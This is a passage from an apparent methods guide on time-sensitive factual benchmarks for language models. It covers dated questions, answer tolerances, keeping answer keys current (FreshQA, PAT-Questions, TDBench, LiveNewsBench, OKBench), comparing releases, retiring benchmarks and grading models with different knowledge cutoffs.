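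Checks after each season would not have caught this change, because no new result caused it. Adding a year to the question doesn't help either. The answer to "Who had the highest career batting average at the end of the 2023 season?" was Cobb until May 2024 and has been Gibson since. To have a lasting answer, the question has to name the record-keeper and the date of the records, as in "According to Major League Baseball's official records on 1 January 2024, who had the highest career batting average?"

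### norregel: dated values in Norwegian law

Laws suit dated questions because an official text sets each value and usually the date it took effect. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) used this to build a benchmark of 916 questions about Norwegian rules. The answers are amounts in kroner, percentages, age limits and multiples of a basic amount that the national insurance system sets each year. In translation, questions about amounts follow the pattern "How many kroner was [name] under [source] as of [date]?"

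A program extracted the values from the open data of Lovdata, a foundation that publishes Norwegian law. It dated each value by looking first for an explicit period or date in the text, then for the words "with effect from", and finally for the day the law came into force. It dropped any year for which it found no sourced date. The latest value in each series also had to match the current text of the law.

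Each question comes with the earlier and later values of the same rule. The scoring program can therefore sort a reply into one of four groups:

- **Correct:** the value for the stated date.
- **Outdated:** an earlier value of the same rule.
- **Wrong:** any other number, including a later value.
- **Uninterpretable:** a refusal, no number, or more than one number.

An ordinary answer key can't show whether a model has old information or is guessing.

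The dates were harder to get right than the values. Before testing any model, Nicolaysen locked the question set three times and reopened it each time, first because 24 questions were about a day before the value applied. In the last check, a language model extracted 40 items again without seeing the stored data. Its results matched all 40 values, 38 of the start dates and 31 of the end dates. After a further audit, five questions still had wrong answers, all because of misdated tax rules. Nicolaysen excluded these and 31 others, mostly questions about a day in February 2027 that the data could not yet cover. The main analysis uses the remaining 880 questions, for values from 2001 to 2026.

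#### What Nicolaysen preregistered

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. Nicolaysen published the first plan on 16 October 2026, minutes before the first test. The list of five models came out only after the analysis, contrary to the plan. The first run could not test the main hypothesis properly, because one of the two strongest models had only nine questions about values newer than its cutoff, and the other had only one.

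Nicolaysen published a second plan the next day, before any of its tests, and chose the models by a rule stated in advance. Three of the eleven models were dropped because Google no longer offered them to new users or the free quota was too small. The table shows the other eight, plus Opus 5.5 from the first run.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Wrong | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (first run) | 46.7% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
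| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1% | 8.8% | 37.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | 11.2% | 44.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.5% | 6.7% | 40.9% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 5.5% | 81.6% | 1.2% |
| NB-Llama 8B | 8.5% | 1.2% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.6% | 4.0% | 50.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.4% | 93.1% |
| NorMistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Even the strongest models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and outdated values account for only a small part of the errors. Of Opus 5.5's 408 wrong answers, 359 matched no value in the rule's stored history. When the model gave an outdated value, it was typically one year old. Amounts were much harder than percentages, with Opus 5.5 getting 32.9% of the kroner amounts right and 70.8% of the percentages. This may be because percentages change less often and are easier to guess. The gap suggests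 that house prices would be among the harder figures to recall.

Haiku 4.5's very low score is weak evidence of how much it knows. In a sample of 30 of its uninterpretable answers, all were refusals. The model behaves similarly on other benchmarks. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of the research group Epoch AI, Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions. In August 2026 Epoch AI added a short instruction to guess, and the average share of questions declined by the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. It then retired its older scores because they were no longer comparable with the new ones. norregel's prompts contain no such instruction.

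#### Before and after the cutoff

Nicolaysen reports results for values that took effect before and after each model's stated cutoff, not for each calendar year. The second run tested three hypotheses:

- **Models give more outdated answers for values newer than their cutoff.** Among interpretable answers from the five models in this test, the outdated share was 17.8 percentage points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9).
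- **Outdated answers are mostly the latest value that differs from the correct one.** This was true of 56.1% of them (46.6 to 65.0), so the result could be due to chance.
- **Models do worse in Nynorsk than in Bokmål, the two written forms of Norwegian.** The difference was only 0.4 points (−0.3 to 1.1), too small and uncertain to settle the matter.

The result for newer values has a flaw, which the preregistered plan anticipated. Recent values have more predecessors than old ones, so a wrong guess is more likely to match one by accident. Depending on the model, questions about values from after the cutoff had on average 7.7 to 9.6 different earlier values, compared with about 6.2 for the rest. When Nicolaysen counted only the latest differing value as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points (−3.6 to 12.7). The original result passes the test specified in the plan, but Nicolaysen does not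 consider it robust.

Models also differed in how they handled values they could not have learned. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same stated cutoff, but Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 30 of the 36 newer questions, compared with only one for Opus 4.6. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not show this difference.

#### Limits

In 234 of the 880 questions, some earlier value equals the correct one, so the scoring program can't distinguish an outdated answer from a correct one. A model may also give an "outdated" answer because it learned the right value but attached it to the wrong year. The stated cutoffs are also uncertain. In 69 of its answers, Haiku 4.5 said its knowledge ended in April 2024, although Anthropic gives July 2025 as the cutoff for its training data. A check of 37 questions from the main set found no wrong answer keys, but because the sample is so small, the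 true share of wrong keys could be as high as 9.5%.

The second run reused the questions from the first, whose results Nicolaysen already knew. Language models did the blind checks and reviewed the first version of the paper. The questions are private, to keep them out of training data, so other researchers can't check the answer keys. Nicolaysen's company sells evaluations, including tests on these questions. The benchmark is still a useful example for other authors, mainly because of how it sources dates and stores earlier values.

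### How much error to accept

norregel requires the exact number, which suits a legal rate. For a house price or a visitor count, many authors will want to accept answers that are close. SimpleQA's original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this with a range for each question.

They first checked whether the sources agreed. A model with access to code compared the stored answer with the original references and with what search-equipped models found. If the sources didn't all fall within 5% of the stored answer, the question was out. This removed 44 questions and left 1,073. Haas and colleagues then set the accepted range according to the kind of number:

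| Kind of number | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | Exact match |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About ±1% |
| Large quantities, generally over 10,000 | About ±5% |

For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The stored answer is 8,282, and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. A reply of 8,333 was wrong under the old instructions but is correct under the new ones.

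On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted nearly all of the questions, so the gain means that about 20 more answers were marked correct. This is a large effect, because the ranges apply only to the numeric questions, about a fifth of the set. For comparison, GPT-5 and o3 are only 0.4 points apart on the final version of the benchmark.

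For small counts, the agreement test is looser than the grading. The stored answer for Radović's games is 25, so a source that gave 24 or 26 would be within 5% and pass the test, but the grading accepts only 25. An author should require sources to agree exactly on small counts.

The widest range of accepted answers can also contradict the question. One item asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 and accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This does little harm if the benchmark tests whether a model has roughly the right information, but it is a more serious problem if the benchmark is meant to show which year's figure the model has.

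### When the range includes last year's figure

A tolerance accepts another year's figure if it is at least as large as the relative gap between that figure and the key:

relative gap = |other year's figure − key| ÷ key

In the Leeds example, the price was £230,000 last year and is £240,000 now, a gap of 4.2%. A tolerance of 5% would accept the old price, so the question could no longer test whether a model is up to date. The real US figures have the same problem.

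| 2024 median | 2023 figure | 2025 figure | Accepted at ±5% | Accepted at ±1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing homes: $407,600 | $389,300 (−4.5%) | $414,300 (+1.6%) | Both | Neither |
| New houses: $420,300 | $428,600 (+2.0%) | $415,000 (−1.3%) | Both | Neither |

With a ±5% tolerance, the answer key for new houses also accepts the median price of existing homes, and vice versa, so the rule that Haas and colleagues use for large quantities is too loose for yearly house prices. Even ±1% is too wide for some statistics. If a country's population grows by 0.5% a year, a ±1% tolerance also accepts the figures for the two previous years.

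A better rule is to base the range on the figures themselves. The question writer finds the other year's figure that is closest to the key and accepts replies within half the gap between the two. An accepted reply is then nearer to the right year's figure than to any other year's. For new houses, the closest figure is the $415,000 for 2025, which is $5,300 away, so the range is $417,650 to $422,950. This includes all three published versions of the 2024 median and a reply of "about $420,000". For existing homes, the same rule gives $404,250 to $410,950. If the next year's figure doesn't exist yet, the writer should recalculate the range when it comes out.

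Sometimes no range works. The Census Bureau first put the median for December 2024 at $427,000, then revised it to $416,900 two months later. Any range that covers both figures also includes the December 2023 median of $418,300. The author then has to name the release in the question or choose a different figure. If a value stays the same from one year to the next, even exact matching can't distinguish the two years, as was the case for 219 of norregel's 880 questions.

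Some researchers would score answers by the size of the error instead of marking them right or wrong. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) tests this on 3,434 questions about dates and durations. Exact match gives an answer that is off by one year, the most common error in the paper's tests, the same score as an absurd one. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, answered that the Ingenuity helicopter took 0.057 days to reach Mars, when the expected answer was 418. That model had the most exact matches, but Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest average error, where each error is the difference between the model's answer and the expected one, divided by their sum.

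Error size is useful for finding wild guesses but poor for detecting stale answers. A model that gives the 2023 median for existing homes instead of the 2024 one is off by only 2.3%, so it would look nearly perfect. It is better to store the figures that a model is likely to confuse with the right one and count how often it gives them.

### A record for each question

The template below stores this information with the question. The house price column uses real Census figures, and the numbers in the goal column are invented. Separate fields for the publisher, the period and the release also make automatic updates easier.

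| Field | House price | Goal total |
|---|---|---|
| Question | According to the U.S. Census Bureau, what was the median sales price of new single-family houses sold in the United States in 2024, to the nearest thousand dollars? | How many goals did the top scorer of [league] get in the 2023–24 regular season, not counting play-offs, according to the league's final table? |
| Kind of question | Dated | Dated |
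| Stored answer | $420,300 | 24 |
| Accepted answers | $417,650 to $422,950 | 24 only |
| Likely confusions | $428,600 (2023); $415,000 (2025); $407,600 (existing homes); $514,500 (mean) | 22 (previous season); 26 (with play-offs); 31 (all competitions) |
| What counts | New single-family houses; a sale counts at signing or deposit | Regular-season league matches |
| Period | January to December 2024 | First to last regular match of 2023–24 |
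| Publisher | U.S. Census Bureau | The league |
| Data version | Release CB26-29, 20 February 2026 | Final table, with its date |
| Saved copy | PDF, with the time of download | Copy of the table, with the time of download |
| As-of date | 20 February 2026 | Date of the table |
| First answerable date (when the information first became public) | January 2025 | Month of the last regular match |
| Known revisions | $420,100 (27 January 2025); $421,000 (25 March 2025) | None |
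| Next check | 24 February 2027, when the Census Bureau starts using a new survey sample | After any announced change to official records |

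## Refreshing the answer key, or retiring the benchmark

The last field in that record gives the date of the next check. A benchmark with hundreds of undated questions needs a routine for these checks. People can look up the new answers, a program can read them from a database, or the benchmark's team can replace the old questions with new ones.

| | People update the answers | A database supplies the answers | New questions replace old ones |
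|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the Leeds question | It stays, and somebody looks up the new price | It stays, and a query reads the new price | It goes, and a question about recent news takes its place |
| Main cost | Staff time at every update | Writing the queries and keeping the data complete | Model fees and checking at every release |
| Typical failure | Updates come late or stop | The query returns an old or partial entry without warning | The new questions test something else |

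### Updating by hand: FreshQA

FreshQA comes from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023). Its 600 questions began as four equal groups:

- **Never-changing:** the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- **Slow-changing**, over several years: the number of vehicle models Tesla offers. Standing records, such as the largest comeback in an NFL game, are also in this group.
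- **Fast-changing**, within a year or less: the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game prize.
- **False-premise:** the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he could not play because of his vaccination status.

Vu and colleagues planned for updates from the start. The question writers gave a source and the year the answer last changed. Each question also has an expected date for its next review, so the maintainers can check only the ones that are due instead of all 600. The team left out any question whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. For example, a top scorer's running total could change twice in a week with two matches.

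At each update the maintainers correct the answers and publish a new dated spreadsheet. Sometimes they have to move a question to a different group. In 2023, for example, a question about how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise because he was unmarried, but it would become fast-changing if he remarried.

The 2023 paper promised regular updates, and the project's page later specified "weekly or upon request". A May 2025 copy of that page, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 54 releases between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025. The average gap was about eight days, and the longest was 47 days, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. The team mostly kept its promise over those 14 months. The copy is too old to show whether weekly releases continued, so anyone using FreshQA now should check the date on the spreadsheet.

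Vu and colleagues paid freelancers $2 for each question they wrote but give no figure for the cost of updates. The one-off audit described earlier cost about six cents a question, mostly in search fees. At that price, checking all 600 questions every week would cost about $1,900 a year, not counting human review of the results. Review dates would reduce this a good deal. Finding people who will do the work every week for years is probably harder than covering the cost.

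The grading model may also need replacing. In May 2025 the project's page still recommended a November 2023 version of GPT-4 for automatic grading, because in a small test its grades matched those of human graders slightly better than a later version's did. An old grader may mark updated answers wrong, so maintainers should retest theirs on questions whose answers have just changed.

Models can answer many of the questions from memory even when the answer key is current. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) ran recent models on the latest version of FreshQA without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% of all questions right, and GPT-5.2 got 47.4% of the fast-changing ones. In April 2023, GPT-4 got no more than 15% of the fast-changing questions right.

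Newer training data probably explain part of the rise. Some answers also stay the same or recur, as when the television series "Succession" won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and again later. A model with old information then answers correctly by luck. This should happen less often with house prices, which rarely repeat exactly.

### Reading the answers from a database

The invented table below holds a league's season totals, as they might stand in the middle of the 2025–26 season.

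| Season | Player | Goals | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Adams | 22 | yes |
| 2023–24 | Adams | 24 | yes |
| 2023–24 | Baker | 19 | yes |
| 2024–25 | Baker | 21 | yes |
| 2024–25 | Adams | 18 | yes |
| 2025–26 | Baker | 9 | no |

This query answers the question "How many goals did the league's top scorer get last season?"

```
SELECT season, MAX(goals)
FROM season_totals
WHERE complete = 'yes'
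GROUP BY season
ORDER BY season DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query finds the highest total in each completed season and returns only the row for the latest one, which gives 21 goals for 2024–25. Once somebody enters the final totals for 2025–26 and marks that season as complete, the same query returns the new answer.

Small changes adapt the query to other kinds of question. With the condition `season = '2023–24'`, the query answers the dated question and keeps returning 24. If the query instead takes the highest total across all complete seasons, it returns the current record, which is also 24.

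The query is only as good as the table, however, and it would run without an error in all of these cases:

| Problem in the table | Result | Effect on the key |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has entered the 2024–25 season | 24 | Stale: the answer for the season before |
| Baker's row for 2024–25 is missing | 18 | Wrong, and never correct for any season |
| Somebody marks 2025–26 as complete too early | 9 | Wrong: a running total |
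| The league takes a goal away from Baker, but nobody changes the row | 21 | Out of date: the official total is now 20 |

The query returns the season along with the total, so a script can reject a result from the wrong season. This would catch the first and third problems. The script could also check that every club has entries for the season, to catch a missing row. Late corrections are harder to find automatically, so somebody should compare the result with the league's final table.

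#### PAT-Questions

*PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 6,172 questions, using Wikidata. The questions are undated or relative, such as which team a player plays for now or which team he played for before that. More than half need two steps, such as finding a player's team and then its head coach.

Each question is stored with the Wikidata identifiers of its subject and of the relation it asks about. To find a current team, the query selects entries with a start date but no end date and sorts them from latest start to earliest. A second version of the query covers entries with a future end date. To find the previous team, the query selects the entry with the most recent past end date.

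If a player changes clubs, an incomplete Wikidata entry can therefore cause several errors:

- If nobody has entered the move, the query for the current team returns the old club.
- If somebody has added the new club but not the end date for the old one, the current team is right. The query for the previous team skips the old club and returns the one before it.
- If the new entry has no start date, both queries ignore it.

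These errors follow from the published queries, but Meem and colleagues do not count how often they occur. They warn that Wikidata is sometimes updated late. They checked 1,000 answers by hand and dropped questions for which the query found nothing. Some of the remaining questions are odd because a program filled in the templates. One asks for the chief executive of Ken Murphy's current employer, and the answer is Ken Murphy.

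Meem and colleagues promised automatic updates every quarter, and anyone can rerun the queries at any time. An update takes little effort because Wikidata's volunteers do most of the work. However, the benchmark depends on those volunteers and on Wikidata itself, which could close as Freebase did. For house prices, a table from the statistical office is a safer source than Wikidata.

#### TDBench and the dates in explanations

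Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, went further with TDBench, which generates the questions as well as the answers. It uses tables in which each row has a start date and an end date:

1. The table's owner states which columns determine another at any given time. For example, a country and a role determine one name. Database researchers call this a temporal functional dependency.
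2. A program writes a query for a row and adds a condition about time. It can use 13 relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other starts.
3. GPT-4o turns the query into a question in ordinary English, and the database supplies the answer.

One of the results asks which president of Brazil left office exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The stored answer is Michel Temer.

Kim and colleagues checked 130 generated questions by hand and found that 91.5% matched their queries. In most of the others, GPT-4o had changed the meaning slightly, for instance from "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister". It also sometimes shortened 1 November to November, which could matter for a figure that changes monthly.

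The rule in step 1 also serves as a check on the data, because two different names for the same post at the same time would break it. But TDBench's tables record only when a fact was true, not when a publisher released or revised it. The Census Bureau's first two medians for 2024, $420,100 and $421,000, would look like a contradiction in such a table. An author working with statistics that get revised should add a column for the data version and state in the query which version to use.

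TDBench also tests whether a model's explanation has the right dates. The model is prompted to give a date, such as when the current office holder's term began, and a second model compares it with the database. On questions from Wikipedia data, eight models gave the right current answer 56.9% of the time on average, but only 35.2% of their replies had both the right answer and the right dates. The gap between the two rates was 42.8 percentage points for questions about same-sex marriage law and 6.2 for those about Netflix shows.

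A wrong start date doesn't make the name wrong, so the lower number is a poor substitute for ordinary accuracy. The second model's judgements were also only 91.1% accurate in a manual check. For yearly figures, however, asking for the period along with the value would be useful. Suppose a model gives 24 goals as last season's total when the right answer is 21. If it adds "in 2023–24", it has probably given the previous season's figure. If it adds "in 2024–25", it has attached the figure to the wrong season or guessed.

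### Writing new questions from the news

RealTime QA, an early benchmark that began in 2022, added new questions every week from news quizzes by outlets such as CNN and The Week. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *OKBench* that it added about 30 questions a week, while Zhang and colleagues report about 10 per release. Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset page, *RealTime QA*, lists 7,877 items, which fits the higher number better. The updates later stopped because manual curation cost too much, according to a 2024 study that Kim and colleagues cite.

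Later projects gave most of this work to language models.

#### LiveNewsBench

LiveNewsBench tests how well models search the web, so its questions concern events too recent for the models to have learned about in training. The team builds each release as follows:

1. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's Current Events archive. It searches about 100 approved news outlets for articles from three days before each event to 11 days after.
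2. GPT-5.1 reads the articles, about five per event, and writes a question that requires more than one of them.
3. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. The program keeps the question only if the two answers agree.
4. GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded version of the writing rules.
5. One of the researchers accepts or rejects questions until 200 have passed.

The researcher rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. An outside researcher rejected 19% of a sample of 100 and agreed with the first researcher on 92% of it. A release of more than 1,100 questions costs an estimated $700, or about 60 cents a question. Only 340 of the questions are for testing, and the rest are for training and validation.

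Without internet access, models did poorly on the 200 checked questions. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 21.5%, partly because it could guess some answers. One question asked which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, and leading models inferred that it was the CIA. GPT-5.2's score rose to 74.0% with a search tool and to 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service.

New questions become less useful for testing search skills as new models come out. The test questions in that release concern November and December 2025, but Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it could answer some of them from memory. Testing its search skills requires newer questions. Zhang and colleagues promised quarterly releases, with human checking for at least two years if there is enough interest.

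#### OKBench

OKBench is cheaper because its releases are fully automated. A program collects the past day's articles from about 30 news outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions for each article, then discards any that are unclear or refer to "the article". On 22 March 2025, this produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21, less than a fifth of a cent each.

Li and colleagues had computer science students check samples of the questions. The students judged 92% of 200 questions to be clear, and all the stored answers in a separate sample matched the articles. The second check compared answers only with the articles, so an error in a news report would carry over into the answer key.

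Some of the "new" questions also ask about old facts. One asks when the boxer George Foreman was born, which a model could easily have learned years earlier. This may be one reason the largest Gemma 3 model got 54.0% right without any articles, when guessing would give 25%. Background knowledge of continuing news stories would also help. With the right article in the prompt, most models with more than about four billion parameters scored 90% or higher.

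#### Why news is a poor source of yearly figures

A news question is rarely an exact replacement for a question about a yearly statistic. For example, one OKBench question asks what share of GDP Keir Starmer had announced the UK would spend on defence, and the answer is 2.5%. That figure is tied to a date, but it comes from an announcement, so there may be no matching figure for the year before or after.

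House prices appear in the news, but one article may quote the Realtors' median and another may quote the Census Bureau's. LiveNewsBench's rules also exclude questions whose answers may change, so undated questions about prices or populations don't qualify.

An author updating a question to this year's figure should keep the wording and the statistic's publisher and change only the year. For example, a question about new houses sold in 2024 would now ask about 2025, and the answer would come from the same Census Bureau table. A simple program can do this for hundreds of statistics at once. News pipelines are better for testing whether a model with web search can find recent events.

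### Why scores from different releases are not comparable

A model's score can fall between releases of a benchmark even if the model has not changed. Meem and colleagues scored several models against answers for December 2021 and for December 2023. On the one-step questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 13.6% to 11.7% and Llama-2-7B from 9.8% to 8.4%, with no date in the prompt either time. A model that knew more of the 2021 answers could lose far more than one or two points.

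If a release has new questions, the score also depends on how hard they are. Changing the scoring rules can affect scores even more. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, describe a leaderboard that for six weeks accepted some answers outside the required format. When the team enforced the format, 185 of 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points.

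#### Frozen, dated releases

Maintainers should keep each release's questions, answers and scoring rules unchanged, and give the release a date or version number. OKBench's identifier contains the date and time, the name and settings of the model that wrote the questions, and a random code. FreshQA's page links to its older spreadsheets, so a researcher can still score a new model against the answers from April 2024.

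This allows a fair comparison of two models, but only if both are tested on the same release. Even then, a model with a later knowledge cutoff may have an advantage. One way to deal with that is to set a separate answer key for each model, as described in the next section.

#### A fixed set of unchanged questions

A benchmark can also keep some questions the same in every release. Suppose each release has 1,000 questions, 200 of which never change. The scores below are invented.

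| | Older model, January release | Newer model, July release |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 fixed questions | 68% | 74% |
| The other 800 questions | 60% | 57% |
| Whole release | 61.6% | 60.4% |

The newer model appears slightly worse overall, but it did better on the only questions both models answered. The July release may be harder, or it may have more questions about events after the newer model's cutoff. A lead of 12 questions out of 200 could also be partly due to chance, so a benchmark that has to distinguish between models of similar ability needs a larger fixed set of questions.

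Dated questions about finished periods are the best choice for a fixed set, provided the periods ended before the cutoff of every model compared. The maintainers should keep these questions private, because a set that never changes has more time to get into training data. Like other stable questions, the fixed set should have its own score.

#### Rerunning older models

The most direct remedy is to run the older models on the new release. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues point out in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) that this takes relatively few resources, because testing a model on new questions requires no retraining.

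Some older models are no longer available, however, as Nicolaysen found when choosing models for the Norwegian law benchmark. Evaluators should therefore save every reply, so that if only the answer key changes, they can regrade the replies without rerunning the model. Regrading also shows how much of a change in score comes from the new key. If the questions are new, the saved replies can't be used, and a maintainer should rerun a few models that are likely to remain available, such as open models with downloadable files.

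### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues define deprecating a benchmark as advising people not to use it for current or future models. They list seven possible reasons to deprecate one and say the list is incomplete. The right-hand column below shows how these reasons apply to yearly figures.

| Reason | Meaning | Example for yearly figures |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score close to the maximum | Every new model knows the populations of large countries in 2020 |
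| Contamination | Models have memorized the benchmark | A model repeats an old stored price when it sees the original wording |
| Statistical bias | Some kinds of answer are too common | Most answers are "yes", so a model can score well without the facts |
| High annotation error rate | Many stored answers are wrong | The author copied mean prices instead of medians |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or models have solved it | The benchmark tests memory, but the product always looks figures up |
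| Invalidated assumptions | The test relies on something that is no longer true | The author assumed that the publisher would keep producing the statistic |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | A city keeps its name but its official boundary moves |

The list does not include stale answers. They are closest to annotation errors, which affect scores in the same way. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, but a sensible test is to compare the share of stale answers with the differences between models' scores. If 4% of the key is stale and the leading models are two points apart, their order may be wrong. That would be a reason to stop using the old scores, but not necessarily to abandon the questions.

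The framework allows a team to withdraw or correct part of a benchmark. For most benchmarks with stale answers, this is better than retiring the whole benchmark. A team with no time for regular updates could remove the undated questions, or add the year for which each stored answer was correct. This keeps the lookup work already done, but it also changes what the benchmark tests, so the result needs a new version number.

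Full retirement makes more sense in a few situations:

- Most of the questions are undated, nobody will maintain them, and the dates of the original answers are unknown.
- The source has closed or changed its definitions, and no equivalent source exists.
- The questions come with outdated passages, and replacing these would cost more than writing a new benchmark.

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend publishing a report that gives the reasons for retiring a benchmark, the timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read earlier scores. A notice should appear wherever the benchmark was published, so that people who download an old copy may see it. If the benchmark has been abandoned, a public body or an industry group could issue the notice. Retiring benchmarks would be easier if each had a named contact and a retirement plan from the start.

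They also argue that AI companies have little reason to give up benchmarks on which their models look good. The developer of a new model may have more reason to give up a benchmark with stale answers, because an old key can lower that model's score. The developer of an older model may benefit from not updating the key.

### Outdated difficulty and outdated answers

A benchmark's difficulty can become outdated while its answer key is still correct. This happened to TW-Formosa-Bench, the part of OpenTWBench that covers everyday life in Taiwan. Huang and colleagues started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open models got wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on these questions. On 24 August 2026, the team fixed that range as the benchmark's difficulty band.

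By 14 October, just over seven weeks later, the public leaderboard had 108 models. Of these, 22 scored above the band, 29 inside it and 57 below it. The best score was 91.6%. Huang and colleagues write that the band held for about six weeks.

That figure may not measure how fast models improved. All seven models in the original group were open, while the three highest scores on the leaderboard belong to Google's closed Gemini models. Leading closed models that existed in August might already have scored above the band.

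The questions could still rank models after the band stopped describing the best ones. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how long a benchmark can rank models and how long a statement about its difficulty stays true. If the band is outdated, maintainers can use the published difficulty data for each question to choose a harder subset, without looking up any answers. A benchmark's description should also give the date of any claim about difficulty and the models it was based on, just as an answer should have an as-of date.

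If some of a benchmark's answers are outdated, selecting harder questions can increase the share of questions with outdated answers. These questions look hard because models with current information are marked wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models often miss would tend to keep them.

Results from successive models can help to tell the two problems apart:

| | Outdated difficulty | Outdated answers |
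|---|---|---|
| Is the key still correct? | Yes | No |
| What newer models tend to do | Match the key more often | Match the key less often and agree on a different answer |
| Remedy | Harder questions or a new selection | A new lookup, a date in the question, or removal |

This only helps choose which questions to check, because newer models may also give old answers or share the same mistake. A benchmark can have both problems. TW-Formosa-Bench includes questions about transit rules and public figures, so some of its answers may go out of date while most of its questions get easier for models. The average score could then keep rising and hide the stale answers.

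## Comparing models whose training data end at different dates

Even with a perfect answer key, an evaluator has to decide how to compare models with different knowledge cutoffs. One option is to test how accurately each model answers users' questions today, which penalizes a model for missing the latest figure. The other is to test how well each model learned what was public before its cutoff, which requires a different key for each cutoff.

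The choice can determine which model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, two models answer 100 undated questions about the yearly median house price in different cities.

| Figure in the reply | Older model, cutoff June 2025 | Newer model, cutoff June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the latest now | 2 | 35 |
| 2024 | 60 | 35 |
| Anything else | 38 | 30 |

The newer model wins by 35 to 2 when both models are graded against today's figures, but the older model wins by 60 to 35 when each is graded against the latest figures published before its own cutoff. Someone choosing an assistant for house buyers needs the first result, while someone comparing two training methods needs the second, because the older model had no chance to learn the 2025 figures.

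### One key for every model

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, defend the first option. Their benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and models answer without web access. They estimated each question's first answerable date (the month when the information needed to answer it became public) and favoured questions with recent dates. They consider any disadvantage for models with earlier cutoffs reasonable, because it rewards recent knowledge. They also call the effect minimal, since fewer than 2% of the questions were first answerable in 2025.

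That percentage understates the disadvantage for some models. A model whose training data end in 2023 also lacks the facts from 2024, which the 2% leaves out. The scoring formula adds to the effect:

score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A refusal or a partly correct answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. If one model answered all the 2025 questions correctly and another guessed wrongly on all of them, their scores would differ by almost four points. If the second model declined to answer them instead, as the instructions encourage when a model is unsure, the gap would be about two points.

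In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. The page gives no new figure for the share of recent questions, but it may have risen, because a recent question is less likely to be easy for every model. For scale, the second and third models on the current list are two points apart, at 48 and 46.

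The argument for a single answer key is reasonable when few of the facts are recent. It is weaker for a benchmark of yearly figures, because most of its answers may be last year's values after each refresh. A low score could then mean only that a model's training data ended before those values were published.

### A separate key for each cutoff

In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) chose the second option for their benchmark, evolveQA. Its 922 questions come from three series of dated documents: announcements about Amazon's cloud service AWS (550 questions), updates to Microsoft's Azure (203) and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks (169). One question is how far back a tool in Amazon's call-centre service can retrieve data, and the answer is 90 days.

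The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find facts that changed over time and write questions about them. They then built the key for each cutoff:

1. They removed every document published after the cutoff.
2. Claude extracted an answer from each remaining document that contained one.
3. It combined these into the current answer, and the researchers kept the answers from individual earlier documents for comparison.
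4. They dropped any question whose answer had not changed before the cutoff.

In a manual check of 100 questions, more than 91% of the stored answers were correct. Building the benchmark cost about $400.

Nakshatri and colleagues tested 12 models with six cutoffs, from August 2023 to August 2024. Another model sorted the free-text replies into current, outdated and incorrect, with about 96% accuracy. The table shows results on the AWS questions for one model per cutoff, except for the middle column, which comes from a separate set of questions about facts that had not changed.

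| Model and cutoff | Free text, changed facts | Free text, unchanged facts | Multiple choice, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, August 2023 | 16% | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, December 2023 | 19% | 33% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, April 2024 | 27% | 46% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini, May 2024 | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, July 2024 | 23% | 42% | 68% |
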